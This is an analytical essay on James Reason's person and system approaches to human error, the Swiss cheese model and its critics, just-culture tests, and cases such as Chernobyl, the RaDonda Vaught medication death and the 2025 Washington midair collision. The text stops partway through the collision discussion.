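# James Reason on human error: the person approach and the system approach

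## Two explanations of human error

In the study of accidents, a human error is an action that does not go as planned, or a plan that was wrong from the start. Investigators find an error near the end of most accident sequences, but they disagree about how to respond to it. In *Human error*, a three-page article published in the medical journal BMJ in March 2000, the British psychologist James Reason described two approaches. People who take the person approach explain an error by the failings of whoever made it, and correct or punish that individual. People who take the system approach expect errors, treat them as consequences of working conditions, and change those conditions and the defenses, which are the devices, people and procedures that stand between a hazard and harm. Reason thought that medicine still relied on the person approach and that this was hindering improvements in safety.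 Airlines, hospitals and, more recently, writers on AI safety have taken up his argument.

Suppose a visitor interrupts a nurse's drug round with a question. The nurse answers, turns back to the trolley, picks up a vial that looks like the right one and injects the wrong drug. On the person approach, this happened because the nurse did not read the label, so the hospital issues a warning, books a retraining session and puts up a poster about labels. Someone taking the system approach asks why anyone can interrupt a drug round, why the pharmacy stocks two drugs in near-identical vials side by side, and why nothing caught the mix-up before the injection. Neither account is false, but a hospital that responds only to the nurse's mistake leaves the next nurse working under the same conditions.

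Reason (1938–2025) was professor of psychology at the University of Manchester from 1977 to 2001. He had started out in medicine, and his early research was on airsickness. He had trouble finding volunteers for it, according to Flight Safety Australia's *The absent-minded professor who made a safer world* (2025). His interest in error began one afternoon in the early 1970s, when he was making tea and his cat started howling for food. He opened a tin and put a large spoonful of cat food into the teapot. It struck him afterwards that the slip, though unintentional, was not random. Spooning something into a container was the right movement for both tasks, and he had merely mixed up the containers. He went on from slips like this to study industrial disasters, in which an equally ordinary lapse can be one cause among many.

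### Errors, violations and their remedies

Reason uses the term "unsafe acts" for what people do wrong in direct contact with a hazard. Some are errors, as in the cat food example, and others are violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule. In a later book, *The Human Contribution*, he stresses that violators intend to break the rule but rarely intend the harm that sometimes follows.

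The motive for a violation also matters. In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason (1998) separates routine violations, which save effort, from necessary violations, which people commit because faulty equipment or a badly arranged workplace makes it impossible to do the job while following the procedure. A nurse who skips a barcode check to save a minute commits a routine violation. If the scanner is broken and the patient needs the drug now, skipping the check is a necessary violation, and Reason would hold the hospital mostly responsible. He also thinks corner-cutting is not always laziness, because skilled workers sometimes find a way to do a job that is both easier and safe.

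Some of Reason's colleagues doubted that "error" names a definite kind of behavior. In *Learning from our Mistakes*, a 1998 report on aircraft maintenance for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the safety consultant David Marx says an error has occurred when people generally agree that someone should have acted differently. This definition makes error a judgment by onlookers. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who argued with Reason for two decades, went further. In a tribute after Reason's death, Dekker recalls maintaining that "human error" is at most a convenient label for blaming front-line staff. Reason agreed that people use the term that way, but he held that slips, lapses and mistakes form a distinct category of human performance, which psychologists can study and organizations can control. If an error is partly a judgment, any count of errors partly reflects the judgments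 of onlookers.

The two approaches recommend different remedies because they explain errors differently. Followers of the person approach attribute unsafe acts to forgetfulness, inattention, poor motivation, carelessness or recklessness, so they try to make people behave less variably. Their methods, according to Reason, include poster campaigns that appeal to fear, additional written procedures, disciplinary measures, the threat of litigation, retraining, and "naming, blaming, and shaming". Followers of the system approach try to make dangerous errors rarer and, since that never fully works, they also try to build systems in which an error does little damage. After an accident, they care less about who made the error than about how and why the defenses failed.

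The system approach can involve changing people as well as the conditions they work in. Reason's program for managing error covers the person, the team, the task, the workplace and the institution. A hospital that takes this approach may well retrain a nurse who made an error, but it won't assume that retraining has solved the problem.

A remedy aimed at the system can still be a bad one. Dekker describes hospitals that tried to protect drug rounds from interruption by having nurses wear high-visibility vests marked "do not disturb" or work inside something like a phone booth. Interruptions became more likely, because colleagues on a busy ward could now see exactly where the nurses were. He gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible.

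### The case against blame

Reason explains the appeal of the person approach before he criticizes it. Blaming an individual is emotionally more satisfying than blaming an institution. People seem free to choose between safe and unsafe behavior, so when something goes wrong, it seems obvious that somebody is responsible. Managers have an interest in separating a worker's unsafe act from any responsibility of the institution, and in Britain at least, this is also legally convenient. These reasons explain why people blame individuals, but none of them is a benefit to patients. Reason had made a weightier concession two years earlier, when he wrote that a small proportion of unsafe acts, such as reckless rule-breaking and substance abuse, deserve severe sanctions, that removing habitual offenders makes a workplace safer, and that a blanket amnesty would have no credibility with the workforce.

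Reason's main objection to blame is that it cuts off information. An organization finds the situations that repeatedly lead to errors by studying mishaps and near misses, and it often hears of these only from the people involved, who will keep quiet if they expect punishment. They need to trust that the organization distinguishes fairly between blameless and blameworthy acts, which is what Reason means by a just culture. Marx gave an example in *Discipline and Human Factors* (1996). A technician parks a turboprop for the night and forgets to chock the wheels, then the wind rises and the aircraft rolls across the taxiway into the grass. A manager who quickly disciplines the technician will learn very little, while one who promises not to may hear what led up to the mistake but will disappoint the regulator, senior management and perhaps the technician's colleagues.

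This is plausible, but when Reason wrote, the argument still rested largely on experience. In the 1998 report, Marx recommended that the FAA sponsor research into how airline discipline and official enforcement affect the reporting of errors, which suggests that the question was still open.

Reason adds that the great majority of unsafe acts are not egregious. If so, punishment is mostly ineffective, since the threat of it can influence a decision but nobody decides to misread a label. Marx records the standard answer that discipline can address conduct around the error that the person did choose, such as working in bad light when a lamp was available. The scope for punishment then depends on how many errors result from such conduct.

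The person approach also hides patterns, because an investigator who looks at one person at a time will not see that the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. Marx repeats a story from David Huntzinger, a former Boeing safety specialist, about an airport where painted lines separated parked vehicles from moving aircraft. A pilot checked that every vehicle was behind its line, pulled in, and struck a catering truck with the wingtip. The pilot and the truck driver both lost their jobs, and so did the pilot and driver in a second collision a few weeks later. After a third collision, the driver lost their job and the pilot, a senior captain, went on unpaid leave. All three aircraft were Airbus A320s, but the lines allowed only for the Boeing 737, whose wingspan is about 15 feet shorter. Huntzinger worked this out in a classroom discussion, and one of the students was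 the official who had led all three investigations.

The story is an extreme case, because the staff had followed the procedure and the only thing to correct was the paint. Broader evidence comes from accidents in which a crew loses track of its position and flies into the ground. Reason cites a Flight Safety Foundation study which found that aircraft without a ground proximity warning system made up less than 3% of the world's fleet but were involved in about half of these accidents. The character of pilots is a poor explanation for that difference. The finding doesn't prove that the missing device was the cause, because about half of the accidents happened on freight, charter or positioning flights, which may differ from scheduled services in other ways. Reason thought that a trap in the workplace was never the whole explanation, since people do not fall into it every time. He looked for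 the rest in pressures such as haste and cost-cutting, which make people more likely to fall into the trap.

### The 90% figure

Reason supports his claim that most unsafe acts are blameless with one figure, from aircraft maintenance, where "some 90% of quality lapses were judged as blameless". He cites Marx's "Discipline: the role of rule violations", a four-page article published in 1997 in *Ground Effects*, a Maintenance and Ramp Safety Society newsletter about reducing errors among maintenance and ground crews.

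Reason does not say how many lapses there were, where they occurred, who judged them or by what standard. When he summarized Marx's article in 1998, he presented it as an argument about discipline and mentioned no count. According to that summary, Marx argued that managers should ask whether a worker took a risk intentionally, not just whether the worker broke a rule. Towing an aircraft through a crowded gate area with nobody watching the wingtips may be reckless whether or not a rule forbids it. In the FAA report of January 1998, Marx wrote that in the "vast majority" of errors the technician was working within the norm of the maintenance organization, but he again gave no number. The 90% figure therefore cannot be checked. It may come from a count of real cases or from an experienced consultant's estimate, and no argument should depend on whether it is 90% or, say, 70%.

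Any count of blameless errors would depend heavily on the standard of judgment. Hobbs (2004) reports a survey of Australian aircraft maintenance engineers in which memory failures, rule violations and knowledge-based errors together made up more than half of the errors. Someone who blames every deliberate violation would judge fewer of these errors blameless than Marx would. "Within the norm" is a generous test, since everyone in a hangar can get used to taking the same shortcut.

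A similar-looking figure has been repeated more widely. An article in Boeing's customer magazine attributes to Reason the view that individual issues account for only 10 to 20% of the actions that contribute to bad events, and system issues for the other 80 to 90%. This figure is about causes, whereas the BMJ figure is about blame, and the nurse with the wrong vial may have been one of the causes without being to blame.

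### Do a few people make most of the errors?

Reason held that error "is not the monopoly of an unfortunate few", and that the best people often make the worst mistakes. Marx gives a small example from a European airline, where experienced technicians made troubleshooting errors more often than junior ones. The junior technicians used the manufacturer's manual, while the experienced ones relied on memory.

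Later research on doctors seems at first to refute Reason's argument. *Prevalence and characteristics of physicians prone to malpractice claims* (Studdert, Bismark and colleagues, 2016) found that 1% of US physicians accounted for 32% of paid malpractice claims from 2005 through 2014. It used 66,426 claims against 54,099 physicians from the National Practitioner Data Bank, a national record of such payments. An earlier Australian study, *Identification of doctors at risk of recurrent complaints* (Bismark, Spittal and colleagues, 2013), examined 18,907 formal complaints that patients had made to health service ombudsmen about some 11,000 doctors over a decade. About 3% of the medical workforce drew nearly half of these complaints, according to Medical Xpress' *Complaint-prone doctors can be identified before complaints occur* (2013).

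But claims and complaints are not the same as errors. A paid claim requires an injury, a patient who pursues it and someone who pays, and most slips never lead to one. A complaint may be about rudeness. Exposure also differs by specialty. According to The Hospitalist's summary of the American study, neurosurgeons have 2.3 times the risk of a repeat claim that internal medicine physicians have. Decision Science News warned against a "bad apples" reading of the Australian data for the same reason, because plastic surgery draws far more complaints than other fields whoever performs it. Some doctors also take on riskier patients. Boodman (2016) reports that when a critic raised this with the news site STAT, Studdert conceded the point but said that it did not explain everything, and that substandard care was the obvious candidate for the rest.

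Chance also partly explains why a few people have most of the accidents. If ten accidents fall at random on a hundred equally careful people, at most ten of them will have all the accidents. The American sample had only 12,327 more paid claims than physicians with a paid claim, so at least 77% of those physicians had exactly one.

Still, luck and specialty do not explain away the finding. In an analysis that took account of specialty and other characteristics, physicians with two paid claims had almost twice the risk of another (hazard ratio 1.97, 95% confidence interval 1.86 to 2.07). If claims fell at random, the ratio would be close to 1. Some doctors are probably more dangerous than their colleagues, though payments do not measure by how much.

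Reason's sentence is still literally true, because the other 99% of physicians accounted for 68% of the claims. But the studies are evidence against treating individuals as interchangeable. A follower of the system approach can accept this fairly easily. If a doctor keeps attracting claims and nobody reviews that doctor's work, the system lacks a defense that the hospital or the licensing board could supply.

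### High reliability organizations

Reason illustrated the system approach with high reliability organizations, which do hazardous work with fewer accidents than one would expect. Social scientists, mainly at Berkeley and the University of Michigan, had studied these organizations for about 15 years because they thought safety researchers knew a great deal about failure but little about success. They had looked at US Navy nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic control centers and nuclear power plants. All are complex, perform exacting tasks under time pressure, and had gone several years with few incidents and almost no catastrophic failures.

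Most managers see differences in how people do a job as the source of unreliability and try to eliminate them. High-reliability organizations treat their staff's adjustments to changing events as one of the main safeguards. Conditions on a flight deck change faster than anyone can rewrite a procedure, so somebody has to notice and compensate. When that works, no accident happens and the adjustment goes unrecorded. To describe this, Reason borrows the organizational theorist Karl Weick's definition of reliability as "a dynamic non-event".

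In routine periods, the ordinary hierarchy runs these organizations. In an emergency, control passes to the experts on the spot, then returns to the hierarchy afterwards. Reason thinks this works because everyone shares clear goals, which he connects with the large number of ex-military staff, even in the civilian organizations. Staff also expect to make errors and train to recognize and recover from them. They rehearse known failures, try to imagine new ones, and treat a local failure as a sign of a wider fault.

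Reason does not address how similar an adjustment that prevents an accident and a violation that causes one can look while they are happening. The operators at Chernobyl were also departing from procedure to get a job done. Variability is a safeguard when people use it well, but knowing this is little help to a hospital manager deciding which departures to allow.

The larger problem is that the researchers picked these organizations because they had few accidents, so the studies cannot show that constant wariness, or flexible control, prevented accidents. Other organizations with the same habits may have had disasters and been left out of the sample. The carriers and power plants may owe their records to money, selective recruitment, strict regulation or luck. A plant with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year would have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. Reason wrote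 in 1998 that when accidents are this rare, year-to-year changes are more likely to be noise than a sign of how safe the system is. To find out whether the habits matter, researchers would have to look for them in organizations that did have accidents, or introduce them in some hospitals and compare those hospitals with others.

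## How the Swiss cheese model explains an accident

When a surgeon operates on the wrong knee, several precautions have usually failed. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists some of them: a convention for marking left and right on X-rays, a rule that the surgeon signs the correct site on first meeting the patient, and a check of the records and the signature in the operating room. Suppose a technician mislabels the X-ray. Normally the surgeon asks the patient which knee hurts and signs that one, which stops the mistake. It reaches the patient only if the surgeon signs without asking and the team then checks the signature against the same X-ray.

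Reason pictured each defense as a slice of Swiss cheese. The holes in a defense open, close and move about, unlike those in real cheese. A check that works on most mornings may fail when operations are running two hours late. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because the next slice is solid at that point. When holes in every slice line up for a moment, the hazard passes through and causes a loss, in this case an operation on a healthy knee.

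### Active failures and latent conditions

Some holes are active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system, such as the technician's wrong label. An active failure takes effect at once and usually doesn't last long. Other holes come from latent conditions, which are weaknesses created by designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, sometimes years before an accident. Reason compared them to pathogens that live in the body and cause disease only in combination with something else. The decision behind a latent condition doesn't have to be a mistake. A hospital may have good reasons to buy a new records system and still find that staff misread its screens.

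Latent conditions do damage in two ways. They provoke errors, as when a hospital cuts a nursing post and the remaining nurses, now more rushed, make more slips. They also leave lasting gaps in the defenses, such as an alarm nobody trusts or a procedure nobody can follow. Cutting the nursing post could do both if the nurse who lost it also did the final check.

Reason wanted safety staff to concentrate on latent conditions. Nobody can foresee the exact form of the next slip, but a manager can look for understaffing or a bad alarm before an accident happens. He compared active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming no matter how many people swat, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed.

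Reason supported this priority in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990) by citing an industry analysis of 180 events at nuclear power plants, which identified 387 root causes. He concluded that people were responsible for at least 92% of the causes but that operators had initiated only about 8%. The 8% appears to be the share of causes under "failure to follow procedures". Including the separate categories for lack of knowledge or training and for miscommunication would raise the figure to about 21%. Reason would say that an operator's lack of knowledge is the training department's failure. That is reasonable, but the 8% then partly reflects his theory, so it is weaker evidence for it than it looks.

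### Chernobyl

Reason illustrated active failures in the BMJ article with the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in April 1986. He wrote that the operators "wrongly violated plant procedures" and switched off one safety system after another, creating the immediate trigger for the explosion. He was more sympathetic in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of *The Human Contribution*. The crew was testing a device meant to power the emergency cooling pumps for the two or three minutes between a power cut and the start of the diesel generators. By Reason's account, an operator let the reactor's power fall too low, and the crew then disabled safety systems so that visiting engineers could repeat the test. He thought the task had made violations inevitable. The test plan required the crew to disconnect the emergency cooling system.

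Much of this story goes back to Soviet experts, who presented it in Vienna in August 1986 and blamed the operators almost entirely. The safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found their explanation plausible and largely repeated it. In its 1992 report *The Chernobyl Accident*, also known as INSAG-7, the group withdrew several of the charges. The chief engineer had authorized disconnecting the emergency cooling system, as the plant's rules allowed, and the group believed that this had no effect on the accident. Another disabled safety system would have shut the reactor down when the turbines stopped. Procedures called for disabling it at low power, and it probably would not have saved the reactor. No rule forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts, although the group thought there should have been one. Even the fall in power may not have been an operator's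 error, since later investigators could not establish its cause.

The group put more weight on the reactor's design, particularly its control rods, which absorb neutrons and so slow the nuclear reaction. Each rod had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the channel. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there sped up at first. In the wrong conditions, an emergency shutdown could therefore cause the surge of power it was supposed to prevent. Engineers had discovered this at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The chief design engineer told the other plants and promised changes to the design, but never made them. Nobody knows for certain what started the final surge, but the group thought that lowering the rods had probably been decisive.

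This is a latent condition in Reason's sense, so the revised account supports his theory better than his own summary does. The BMJ article came out eight years after the revision, and by then it was misleading to present the disabled safety systems simply as violations.

The revision still faulted the operators. They ran the test at 200 megawatts when the plan specified 700, and changed the procedure on the spot. They also broke a rule that was in force by leaving too few rods in the core. The IAEA group called their critical actions "most ill judged". But the plant had made the rod rule hard to follow. The equipment that calculated the margin was about 50 meters from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation. The operators also believed that the margin was for keeping the power evenly distributed, and did not know that the reactor became less stable as the margin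 shrank.

The Swiss cheese model leaves out two features of this accident. First, the emergency shutdown probably made the hazard worse, whereas a slice in the model can only stop a hazard or let it through. Second, the holes lined up because they shared a cause. The operators raised nearly all the rods, which made the reactor unstable and also left the emergency shutdown unable to act quickly.

### Defenses that fail together

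Several defenses can protect much less well if a single cause can make them all fail at once. Reason gave no formula for this, and the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose a hospital has four defenses against some hazard, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all four fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, so 1 hazard in 10,000 gets through. Now suppose that on 1% of occasions something such as a badly understaffed night makes all four fail at once, and that on other occasions they still fail independently. The probability that a hazard gets through becomes 0.01 + (0.99 × 0.0001), or about 1 in 99, which is about a hundred times higher.

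| Defenses | Shared cause, on 1% of occasions | Hazards that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Four | None | 1 in 10,000 |
| Five | None | 1 in 100,000 |
| Four | Opens all four | About 1 in 99 |
| Five | Opens all five | About 1 in 100 |
| Five | Opens four, leaves the fifth alone | About 1 in 990 |

A fifth defense reduces the risk very little if the understaffed night disables it too, but cuts it by a factor of ten if it works regardless of how many staff are on duty. The hospital would also have trouble noticing the problem by testing its defenses one at a time, because each would fail 10.9% of the time instead of 10%, a difference that would take thousands of trials to detect.

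These numbers support Reason's advice to drain the swamps better than his own argument did, because latent conditions such as understaffing tend to weaken several defenses together. They also suggest a correction to his 1990 assumption that the likelihood of an accident depends on the total number of latent failures in a system. A single weakness that affects every defense can be more dangerous than several that affect one defense each.

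### The model before 2000

The model predates the well-known BMJ article. Larouzee and Le Coze, in *Good and bad reasons* (2020), trace it to an evening in a pub in 1987. Reason was struggling with his book *Human Error* and thought he should be able to say what ought to go right before trying to understand what went wrong. His companion John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew overlapping planes on a paper napkin, and Reason added the holes. Nuclear engineers already built plants with several layers of protection, an approach they called defense in depth. Wreathall and Reason extended the idea to people and organizations.

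The version Reason published in 1990 differs from the familiar cheese slices because only the last of its five planes is a defense. The first four represent senior decision makers, line management, working conditions and the work itself, which are the parts of any organization that produces something. The diagram shows how a bad decision at the top leads to an unsafe act at the bottom. Reason wrote of latent "failures" or "errors" at the time, but later switched to "conditions" on Wreathall's advice, because a decision can create a weakness without being an error.

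Rob Lee, who headed Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation in the early 1990s, came up with the Swiss cheese image. Reason kept redrawing the model, and in 1993 he added a separate path by which management decisions weaken the defenses directly. Studying accidents such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger had convinced him that a disaster can happen without any error by front-line workers.

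Reason's 1997 book, *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, has two diagrams of the model. Hopkins (2023) reproduces both in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*. One is the familiar plain row of slices, which therefore predates the BMJ article. The other is more detailed. Below the defenses, a triangle shows organizational factors leading to workplace factors and then to unsafe acts, and another path runs from latent conditions straight to the defenses.

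In the BMJ, Reason was writing for doctors who knew less about human factors than people in aviation or nuclear power, and he used a simple figure with slices, an arrow and the words "Hazards" and "Losses". The figure no longer shows the causal pathways, so only the text explains where the holes come from. That is a serious omission, because the two approaches to error disagree about where the holes come from. A manager who favored the person approach could write an employee's name beside each hole without contradicting the figure.

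Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, tested how well people understood the BMJ figure. He surveyed people at a healthcare quality conference and online, and analyzed the answers of the 85 who said they knew the model well. They saw the figure without its labels and ticked every statement they thought applied. They averaged 15.3 correct answers out of 23, compared with the 11.5 expected from random ticking. Only 31% recognized an active error as one of the holes, and slightly more thought an active error was the alignment of the holes.

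The average score is less impressive than it sounds, because Perneger counted an unticked wrong statement as a correct answer. Of the 23 statements, 12 were wrong, so a blank sheet would have scored 12. On the other hand, people often tick the best answer and move on, which may be why 89% said that plugging a hole would make the system safer and only 32% said the same of adding a slice. The respondents were volunteers, nobody had validated the questionnaire, and Perneger marked it against his own reading of the model. Still, the respondents disagreed about where the error was in the picture, so two colleagues who both talk about Swiss cheese may well mean different things.

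### The critics

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, regards the Swiss cheese model as a new version of Herbert Heinrich's domino model. In 1931 Heinrich, an American safety writer, compared an accident to a row of falling dominoes, starting with a worker's ancestry and social environment and ending with an injury. Leveson argues that Reason assumed that the defenses were independent, treated an operator's unsafe act as the final event, and ignored underlying causes other than missing barriers.

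Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University, replies that Leveson has confused two kinds of cause. In a row of dominoes, the fall of the first is sufficient to bring down the last. In Reason's model, each failure is necessary but not sufficient on its own, because if one defense fails, the next will normally hold. An investigator who uses the model looks for things without which the accident would not have happened, which is useful for prevention even if nobody can predict the next accident. Hopkins is right about this, and Reason had described the causes of accidents as "necessary but singly insufficient" in 1990. Leveson's last two charges also do not apply to the 1997 book, whose fuller diagram covers underlying causes and allows for accidents without any unsafe act.

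Leveson's point about independence is harder to dismiss. Hopkins concedes in a footnote that defenses are often not fully independent and that the collapse of one sometimes causes the rest to collapse, but he says this "is not the fault of the model". When this happens, the defenses behave very much like dominoes. Reason's theory allows for it, because a single latent condition can open many holes. But nothing in the BMJ figure suggests that two slices might share a weakness, and most people know the model from figures like that one. Larouzee and Le Coze observe that critics target the BMJ version and neglect the others. Leveson and Hopkins are therefore largely arguing about different diagrams.

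Dekker objects that the model is linear and static. In his 2015 book *Safety Differently*, he associates it with a Newtonian view in which every effect has an equal cause, whereas real disasters can have small and ordinary causes. Hopkins refutes this argument by pointing out that Newton's third law is about forces. A light pull on a trigger can kill someone without breaking any law of physics, and Reason's model does not require a large accident to have a large cause.

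A simpler objection remains, which Dekker repeats in his tribute to Reason. The model shows holes but explains little about how they grow, for example when a crew takes a shortcut, nothing happens, and the shortcut slowly becomes normal. Calling the model "static" is not quite fair, because Reason's holes do move, but he doesn't explain what moves them. Dekker recalls that Reason once drew a mouse nibbling at one of the slices, which illustrates the problem but doesn't solve it. Larouzee and Le Coze accept that other researchers, notably the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, did more to explain how people's everyday adaptations combine to cause an accident. They defend the model because it brings senior managers into the explanation and because people from different professions can share it. More recently, Cova and Farnese (2025), in *A temporal perspective for incident analysis*, have tried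 to add time to the model, using the wreck of the cruise ship Costa Concordia as their case.

Dekker also holds the model partly responsible for the nurses' "do not disturb" vests, which led to more interruptions. A hospital that thinks of safety as adding slices may not ask how a new slice will affect the ward. The control rods at Chernobyl are a much more serious example of a defense that does harm. Reason recognized the general problem, and warned in 1990 that elaborate defenses make a system opaque to the people who run it. The vests are therefore a better argument against taking the picture literally than against his theory.

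Other critics find the model too vague for investigators to use because it does not define what counts as a slice or a hole. In 1990 Reason called the terms of his own pathogen metaphor "unacceptably vague". The best-known remedy is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann published through the FAA in 2000. Investigators sort the human causes of an accident into named categories at four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision and organizational influences. This largely resolves the vagueness for human failures. But the levels resemble the first four planes of the 1990 diagram and none covers the defenses, so HFACS is less help in explaining why nothing stopped the error. Putting a failure in a category also does not show that it caused the accident.

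In 2006, Reason acknowledged that no "crucial experiment" could refute the model and that he had never meant it to be scientific in that sense. After any accident, an investigator can find some defenses that failed and call them holes. In 1990, however, Reason had written that the pathogen metaphor would have no value if people could identify latent failures only in hindsight. He said researchers needed to find general warning signs and show that these were connected with accidents in many kinds of system. One study he cited came close to doing this. It compared safe and unsafe companies that were otherwise similar, and found that the best indicator of safety was top management's concern for it, followed by an effective system for collecting safety information. That is encouraging, although well-run companies may be safer for other reasons too. Chernobyl at least shows that people can find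 a latent condition in advance, since engineers knew about the problem with the control rods three years before the explosion.

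## Blame and redesign in aviation and medicine

A manager who thinks most errors come from the system still has to decide what to do about the person who made one. Reason's 1997 book, *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, offers a procedure for this, usually called the culpability test. It turns just culture into something a manager can apply, because the manager asks the same questions about everyone and staff can work out in advance how their own case would go. Traficom's *Decision making chart*, from Finland's transport regulator, and a summary by Vietnam Airlines are both based on it. The questions run in this order:

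1. Did the person intend the harm? If so, this is sabotage or something like it.
2. Had the person taken a prohibited substance? Someone who took it because of an illness is less to blame.
3. Did the person knowingly break a rule? If so, the manager checks whether the rule was available, workable and easy to understand. Breaking a good rule may be reckless, but if nobody could have followed the rule, the system induced the violation.
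4. Could someone else, equally motivated, competent and qualified, have made the same error in similar circumstances? This is the substitution test, and the person's peers should judge it. If they say yes, the person is probably blameless. If they say no, the manager looks for gaps in training, selection or experience before considering negligence.
5. Has the person committed unsafe acts before? A bad record doesn't prove guilt, but it may mean that the person needs training or counseling.

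Other industries have adapted the test. Network Rail's *A guide to using the fair culture flowchart*, written for Britain's railways, puts a "foresight test" before the substitution test. The foresight test is roughly whether the person had already done something that a competent colleague would know makes errors more likely, such as working after a night without sleep. In the version used by the University of Maryland Medical System (UMMS, 2020), a manager consoles someone who made a simple error and coaches someone who took a risk. In both cases, the manager also looks for a system failure.

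The result of the substitution test depends heavily on whether a hospital asks if another competent person *could* have made the same error or if most competent people *would* have made it. The first question will excuse nearly everyone, because almost any error is one that another competent person could make. Far fewer errors meet the second standard, so a hospital that uses it will blame some people for rare but innocent slips.

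### The case of RaDonda Vaught

On December 26, 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, was waiting for a scan and asked for something to calm her claustrophobia. A doctor ordered Versed, a sedative. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse who was helping across the unit while training a new colleague, could not find it in the automated dispensing cabinet. She used the override, which lets a nurse take out a drug before a pharmacist has reviewed the order. According to television station WBIR, she then typed "VE" and took the first drug on the list. The drug was vecuronium, which paralyzes muscles, including those used for breathing. Vaught injected Murphey with it and left. A hospital transporter later found Murphey unresponsive, and she died that night.

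Vaught admitted the mistake the same afternoon, and the hospital fired her in January. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years of probation.

Nobody claimed that Vaught meant to harm the patient or was impaired, so the first two questions are easy. The rest are harder because she did several things wrong. In the NHS version of the test released by EPUT, a health trust in Essex, the manager must assess each act separately, which matters in Vaught's case.

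Vaught used the override knowingly. A warning on the screen said it was for urgent orders, and this order was not urgent. A pharmacist had approved the Versed ten minutes earlier, so she could have taken it out normally. But Vaught told the state nursing board in 2021 that nurses overrode the cabinet every day, and the hospital had introduced a new records system the month before the error. If she was right, nurses did not follow the rule in practice, and Reason would attribute much of the violation to the hospital.

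The cabinet's design made it easy to pick vecuronium by mistake. It searched for generic names by default, and Versed is a brand name for midazolam, so any nurse who typed "VE" without changing that setting would have seen vecuronium and not Versed.

The unread label is the most damaging part of the case for Vaught. The vial's cap warned that the drug was a paralyzing agent. Vecuronium is a powder that has to be mixed with liquid, while Versed needs no mixing. Vaught read the mixing instructions on the back but did not recheck the name. Giving the wrong drug is apparently the most common error with these paralyzing agents, so other practitioners clearly could do the same, but it is much less likely that most nurses would have missed every one of those cues.

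She also left without monitoring the patient. The hospital shares the fault for this, because its policies did not say how, or how often, staff should monitor a patient after giving such a drug. Radiology nurses had refused to give the sedative because the patient would need monitoring. A technician recalled asking Murphey's own nurse whether Murphey would need it and being told that she would not.

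By Reason's test, Vaught may have been negligent in one act, and the hospital helped cause the others. That might justify dismissal, but it only weakly supports a criminal conviction. However, Reason designed the test for employers, and a jury has to apply the law.

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance for older Americans, inspected the hospital almost a year after the death. Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt’s Medicare contract after fatal medication error* reports that the agency gave the hospital until December 9, 2018, to correct its deficiencies or lose its Medicare agreement. The official form, CMS's *Vanderbilt Corrective Plan* (2018), is 56 pages long. The inspectors found that the hospital had not reported the death to the state and had no record of anyone telling the medical examiner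 about the drug error. Radiology had no barcode scanners to catch a wrong drug. The hospital took vecuronium off the override list after the death, but left rocuronium, a similar drug, available because emergency teams need it quickly.

The lead investigator testified at the trial that the hospital bore a heavy burden of responsibility, but prosecutors charged only the nurse. Removing a drug from the override list protects the next patient whichever nurse is on duty. The conviction seems to have added little to that protection, and may have done harm if other nurses now hide their errors. In 2024 Kentucky passed a law shielding health workers from criminal charges over harm to patients, except for gross negligence and deliberate or similarly serious misconduct.

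### European aviation law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) made just culture part of aviation law. The legal definition, which Traficom reproduces, describes a culture in which front-line staff are not punished for actions, omissions or decisions that fit their training and experience, but "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts" are not tolerated. Employers may not use a worker's safety report against that worker except in serious cases, which the preamble describes as willful misconduct, or a severe disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility.

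This would not have settled an argument about Vaught. A prosecutor would say that the warning on the cap made the risk obvious. Her lawyer would reply that she never took in the warning and so could not have disregarded it. In *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, a chapter of his book *Just Culture*, Dekker criticizes drawing a line between acceptable and unacceptable acts. He has long argued that someone has to decide where the line goes, so what matters is who has the power to decide. That is a good reason to let peers make the judgment, as Reason wanted, but not to do without a line, because staff who have no idea what their employer will punish are even less likely to report errors.

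### The 2025 collision near Washington

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. It would have been easy to blame the helicopter crew or the controller. The helicopter was above the maximum altitude for its route. Its instructor pilot twice told the controller that the jet was in sight and asked for visual separation, meaning the crew would watch the jet and keep clear of it. The controller approved both requests and did not issue a safety alert.

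The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, went much further. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, its chair, Homendy (2026), told Congress that the crews and controllers were all qualified and probably not fatigued. One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters. He recalled feeling "a little overwhelmed" when he had about ten aircraft, and he had 12 about 90 seconds before the collision. He told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the key words. An assistant controller, whose job included spotting conflicts, was writing down what the helicopters were doing. Combining the airplane and helicopter positions had therefore overloaded both the controller and the assistant who was supposed to catch his mistakes. The tower had enough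 staff that night to separate the positions.

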